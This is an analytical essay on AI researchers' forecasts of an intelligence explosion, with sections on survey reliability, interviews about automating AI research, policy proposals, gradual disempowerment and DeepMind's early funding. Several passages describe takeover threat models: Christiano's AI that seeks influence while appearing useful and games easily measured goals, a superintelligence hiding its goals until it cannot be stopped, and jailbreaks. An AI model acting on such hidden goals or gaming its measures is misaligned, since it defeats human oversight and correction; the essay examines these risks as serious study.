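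In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. That date fits well with those from the other surveys, but it is harder to use. AI Impacts points out in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

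AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median respondent put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Respondents were split on which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

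AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, well before they were published. At that time AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, so the answers can't show what researchers think now that AI writes most of that code.

### How far to trust the surveys

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two dates should be close together, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Researchers whose forecasts depend so heavily on phrasing probably don't have firm views about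 an intelligence explosion either.

Critics have attacked the surveys for other reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* appeared soon after the 2023 results, which had led to headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Nine in ten people invited to the latest survey didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. In an FAQ on the surveys, Grace argues that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Her team checked the 2023 survey for response bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about groups the team could identify in advance, but it doesn't show whether people who didn't reply held different views about AI.

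The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts invites people who publish at the main conferences, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented. If company researchers are more likely to expect an intelligence explosion, the surveys will understate how many researchers expect one.

Researchers also answer differently when a question doesn't name a danger. Those who described their worries in their own words for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* seldom mentioned extinction, and only 3 per cent gave existential risk as their main concern. Someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, so this is compatible with AI Impacts' results. But it suggests that most AI researchers don't think much about a Singularity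 unless asked.

### Twenty-five conversations

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers stayed anonymous.

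Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly worried that it would make the other dangers worse by speeding everything up, and that governments and the public would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The other 23 did not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. Sixteen of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people both expressed such doubts and put automated research among the worst risks. Some thought a shortage of computing power or data would slow the process. One interviewee expected gradual change that everyone could watch, and objected to treating self-improvement as something that doesn't exist today and will one day suddenly work.

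Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but AI models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The student added that even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. A professor, by contrast, described much of AI research as a huge search through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

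The result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who found the subject silly had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. They chose seven interviewees for their papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight from workshops on related subjects. They found the other ten through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research. They asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, which probably helped, but everyone they reached that way was still connected to someone who had thought about the question.

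The counts are also slightly uncertain. Field and colleagues used Claude to classify people's positions on several questions, including how serious this risk was, and only one person identified the themes in the interviews. They didn't measure how much a second reader would have agreed.

### Companies and universities

The clearest disagreement was between company researchers and academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it, while a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem.

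People on each side had an explanation for the other's view. Sceptics noted that companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Universities reward criticism, and one professor said that colleagues take a lack of it as a sign of ignorance. Several people also mentioned the risks of sounding strange. One interviewee said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought that academics feared for their funding.

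This stigma makes scepticism hard to interpret. If academics who take an intelligence explosion seriously keep quiet about it, their colleagues will think the idea has less support than it does. Stigma should affect anonymous surveys less than public statements, which may partly explain why AI Impacts found so much more openness to the argument than the AAAI panel reported. AAAI published the names of the panel's members, so readers could connect them with the views the chairs reported.

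Some interviewees said that strong believers leave universities for the companies, so the divide would exist even if nobody changed their mind after arriving. But working at a company may also change people's minds. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched systems overcome one supposed limit after another, and remembered the arguments that had turned out to be false.

The four who had left leading companies still had the experience but no longer had an employee's incentives, and they disagreed about how clear the path was. Four people can't settle the matter, and some may still own shares in their old employers, but their answers don't support the idea that everyone who sees the work up close becomes convinced.

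The gap could easily widen. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to use research-capable AI only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it publicly. If companies keep it internal, academics will have to judge an intelligence explosion without access to the systems most likely to cause one.

Academic opinion appears to have begun to shift. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, university researchers remain rather more cautious about the future, but they now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they carry on with their lives as before.

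A poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found something similar. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of 103 researchers, 26.2 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed and 2.9 per cent thought it would never happen. The poll described this as AI speeding up its own research and development with little human involvement. It also found that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Many of these researchers evidently believe in recursive self-improvement but doubt that it will produce a superintelligence by itself. The sample is small, so these figures are rough at best.

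### From reassurance to warning

In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues took nearly the opposite position to the AAAI panel's. They argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think this could set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

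The list of authors is unusually broad. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are also on it, as are the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and Tom Davidson of Forethought. Prominent people in universities and companies agree that the possibility is serious, despite the divide that Field and colleagues found.

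Their first priority is for governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. The companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, so Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast progress is and how people supervise the systems. Independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it for its own research, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured more transparency, but they were split over fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response. One of them pointed out that the more precisely a government defines such a line, the less the line has to do with the danger.

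The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments might let a company continue only if it monitors its automated research properly, or limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular work in a data centre and to check that other countries keep to an agreement. Chan and colleagues recognise that officials could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

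The third is to prepare society to adapt. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, as well as better defences against engineered diseases. They also want work to start now on legal limits on how governments use AI, because new laws can take years.

Two of the 22 had been on the AAAI panel. Horvitz commissioned and co-chaired it, and McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took part and went to Asilomar. In 2009 they belonged to a group that advised telling the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In a paper they signed in 2026, they asked governments to prepare for one. At the least, this shows that serious researchers who had considered the idea when it was unfashionable now think it needs urgent attention. It also shows that interest in the idea isn't limited to futurists and people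 from the existential-risk organisations.

Horvitz and McIlraith's signatures are much weaker evidence about the field, because they were two of 25 panellists and the other 23 didn't sign. "Overall skepticism" described the group, so either of them may have been less sceptical than the rest in 2009, or among those who asked for more research on the question. They also may not have changed their minds about the odds. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance in 2009 could have called it unlikely then, and could give it the same chance in 2026 but want governments to prepare because AI now does part of the research.

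The two documents also came about differently. AAAI's president chose a panel and its chairs summarised what the members thought, whereas people sign a paper like Chan and colleagues' because they already agree with it. Researchers who reject its argument don't appear on the list, and nobody knows how many there are. To show that researchers in general had changed their minds, someone would have to ask a broad sample of them the same question before and after. AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median answer stayed at about an even chance.

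## Whether the organisations' plans need a Singularity

AI researchers give the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being correct, so it matters how useful each organisation's plan would be without an explosion. The table compares three possible speeds of AI progress. Progress is explosive if AI takes over its own development and makes years of improvement in months. It is fast but steady if AI learns to do most human work within about twenty years but doesn't speed up its own development much. It is slow if AI takes most of a century to learn to do that work.

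| Plan | Explosive | Fast but steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's international halt | Most urgent, and has to start before the explosion does | Still needed if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, but governments have longer to agree | Weaker, because researchers may find safer methods first |
| The Lifeboat Foundation's protective technology | Helps against new diseases but not against a superintelligence | Useful where defences keep pace with weapons | Mostly still useful, since engineered viruses don't require advanced AI |
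| Forethought's preparation | Most needed, with very little time for treaties | Nearly all still useful | Expert training still useful, but little of it urgent |
| Kurzweil's wait for merger | Fails if machines overtake people before brain links exist | Works only if the links arrive in time | Safer, but most people alive today would miss it |

MIRI's case for a halt depends on the assumption that people couldn't correct a superintelligence's goals. If such a machine could hide its goals until it was too strong to stop, it would be dangerous even if it took forty years to develop. An intelligence explosion would mainly change how soon the treaty enforcing the halt has to be ready. It would also make the treaty harder to enforce, because better software would let a country do forbidden work with fewer chips, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller data centres.

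Forethought's plan depends on technology advancing quickly, but not on AI improving itself. If a century's worth of new technology took a century to arrive, governments could deal with most of the problems one at a time, as they have before.

Kurzweil is the person most closely associated with the Singularity, but an intelligence explosion would damage his plan the most, because software can improve much faster than surgeons can test brain implants.

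### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known arguments for existential risk involve a machine that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and without any AI planning it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
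2. People influence these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
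6. People could eventually lose all meaningful influence, and perhaps even the means to stay alive.

The second step is the most important. Pay for human work has made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for more than a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. Cafés sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI did that work, most of the money would go elsewhere. The economy might still grow quickly, but people would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

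Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they worry about security forces that never refuse orders, and add that an automated police force might stop protests before they began. Culture could change in a similar way, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that did people no good. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

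Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would become dependent on the state just when the state no longer depended on them. They also expect companies and countries that insist on human decisions to lose to competitors that don't. They suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

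Oil states are good but mixed evidence that a government may neglect people it doesn't need. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway isn't a full test, though, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

The last step also needs more support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI isn't an existential catastrophe as long as people can realistically take them back. Kulveit and colleagues give a better explanation of how people might lose influence than of why they could never regain it. Their best reason for thinking the loss would be permanent is that an automated police force would remove the threat of revolution, which has restrained even dictators.

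Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI that can outcompete people at nearly everything, because governments and companies would still need people if AI remained a tool that made human workers more productive. The argument doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

### Christiano's slower transition

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how developers train AI. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two problems that could lead to a loss of control without a sudden takeover.

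The first is that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because nobody can quickly check the answer. A police force run by AI might reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them. People would correct such failures at first, but Christiano expects the system to become too complicated for them to understand. Many would still be getting richer, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

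The second problem is that training rewards good performance regardless of the AI's motive. An AI that sought influence would have a reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. Developers might then select such systems without realising it. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. If it happened often, a war or natural disaster could set off failures in many automated systems at once, when people could no longer manage without them.

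In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a rich person whose orders nobody carries out and who can never find out whom to blame. He said people might be unable to take the work back because they would have no other way to get it done as efficiently, and because AI systems might by then greatly outnumber them and run most of the armies that mattered.

Christiano's transition is slow only compared with an explosion that takes weeks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a recent rate of roughly 3 per cent. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between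 AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky might say one month.

Christiano therefore makes a good case that people could lose control without an overnight explosion, but he doesn't show that this could happen at any speed. A transition that gave people five years to adapt could easily be too fast for them to stay in control, and many people would call that a Singularity. He also wrote that faster progress makes both problems worse.

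A slower transition might not prevent one group from taking over either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued this in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He was responding to people who expect something like a much faster Industrial Revolution, in which technology spreads among many rivals and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. His argument is a weaker basis for a plan than Christiano's two problems, which could arise even if no group was ahead.

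### Time to correct mistakes

A slower transition is less worrying mainly because people could learn from mistakes. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that make an AI ignore its safety rules. If AI improves slowly, developers can block each trick after someone finds it. If it improves very fast, they may have to find them all before release, because the system could become too powerful to change safely.

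In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate how much people would resist. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections, for example, might soften the loss of jobs.

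This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would drift quietly into powerlessness, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since the machine-breakers didn't stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer that resistance in one country won't help much if its rivals carry on. Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee success either. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer within a few years of the hole's discovery, but they have known about climate change for decades and still haven't stopped it.

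People could also keep the power to correct mistakes by requiring human approval for important actions. In one of Luuk's simulations of purely digital work, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a much less intelligent one. When some steps required slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. Such checks would be useful whether or not AI progress was explosive. But they slow down useful work, so the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would give companies and armies a reason to remove them. A slower transition gives people more time to agree on keeping the checks, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

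Jedlička adds that society could change abruptly before any technological Singularity, simply because people expect one. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, what the organisations tell people about the future may itself have large effects, and critics have accused them of doing harm in two ways.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information and making biased decisions. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses, the editors of *Nature* called for people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

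In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

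The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Reading about existential risk had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about it rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the best evidence that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. That result narrowly missed significance after statistical correction, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.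 Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, when extinction warnings were often in the news, so the experiments couldn't compare today's public with one that had never heard such warnings.

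A more serious limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi surveyed members of the public, whereas the critics worry largely about governments, newspapers and funders. People can rate two dangers as more serious at the same time, but a government can't spend the same money or official's time twice. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes was suitably cautious, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

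Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Officials have paid more attention to the warnings. The White House and Downing Street were both discussing existential risk from AI in 2023. Distraction is most plausible among officials, but the experiments provide the least evidence about them.

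### The Summit and DeepMind

The other charge, which overlaps with the TESCREAL critique, is that people who feared superintelligence helped bring it closer. There is good evidence for a link, at least for DeepMind.

Peter Thiel helped fund the Singularity Summit and met Demis Hassabis there, according to a profile reproduced on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that they talked at a party in Thiel's home. Both accounts can be true if the party was for people attending the Summit.

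Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel loved the game. He opened with chess rather than his company, talking about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his two co-founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Jaan Tallinn, who has given money to existential-risk organisations, also invested in DeepMind. According to a comment apparently by Tallinn himself on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, though people sometimes describe him as one of its original backers.

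The claim that Yudkowsky's movement caused faster progress goes further than these facts. Altman made it in his 2023 post about Yudkowsky, crediting him with helping DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The journalist Keach Hagey makes a similar case in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), which describes Yudkowsky as a major influence on Thiel's early investments in AI and an inspiration to one of DeepMind's founders.

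Altman's account is some evidence because he was there when OpenAI began, though he was also teasing one of his fiercest critics. He has less direct knowledge of DeepMind's early funding. Hassabis said he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year, so he would probably have looked for another introduction without the Summit. But the movement provided more than an introduction. In 2010 very few investors would have considered a company that wanted to build AGI, and if Hagey is right, Thiel was one of them partly because of Yudkowsky.

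If DeepMind had started years later, AI might have been delayed by less time than that. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest with a large neural network trained on graphics chips. Technology companies were soon competing to hire people who understood the method. The movement probably helped two of the leading AI companies start when they did, but nobody has shown how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result.
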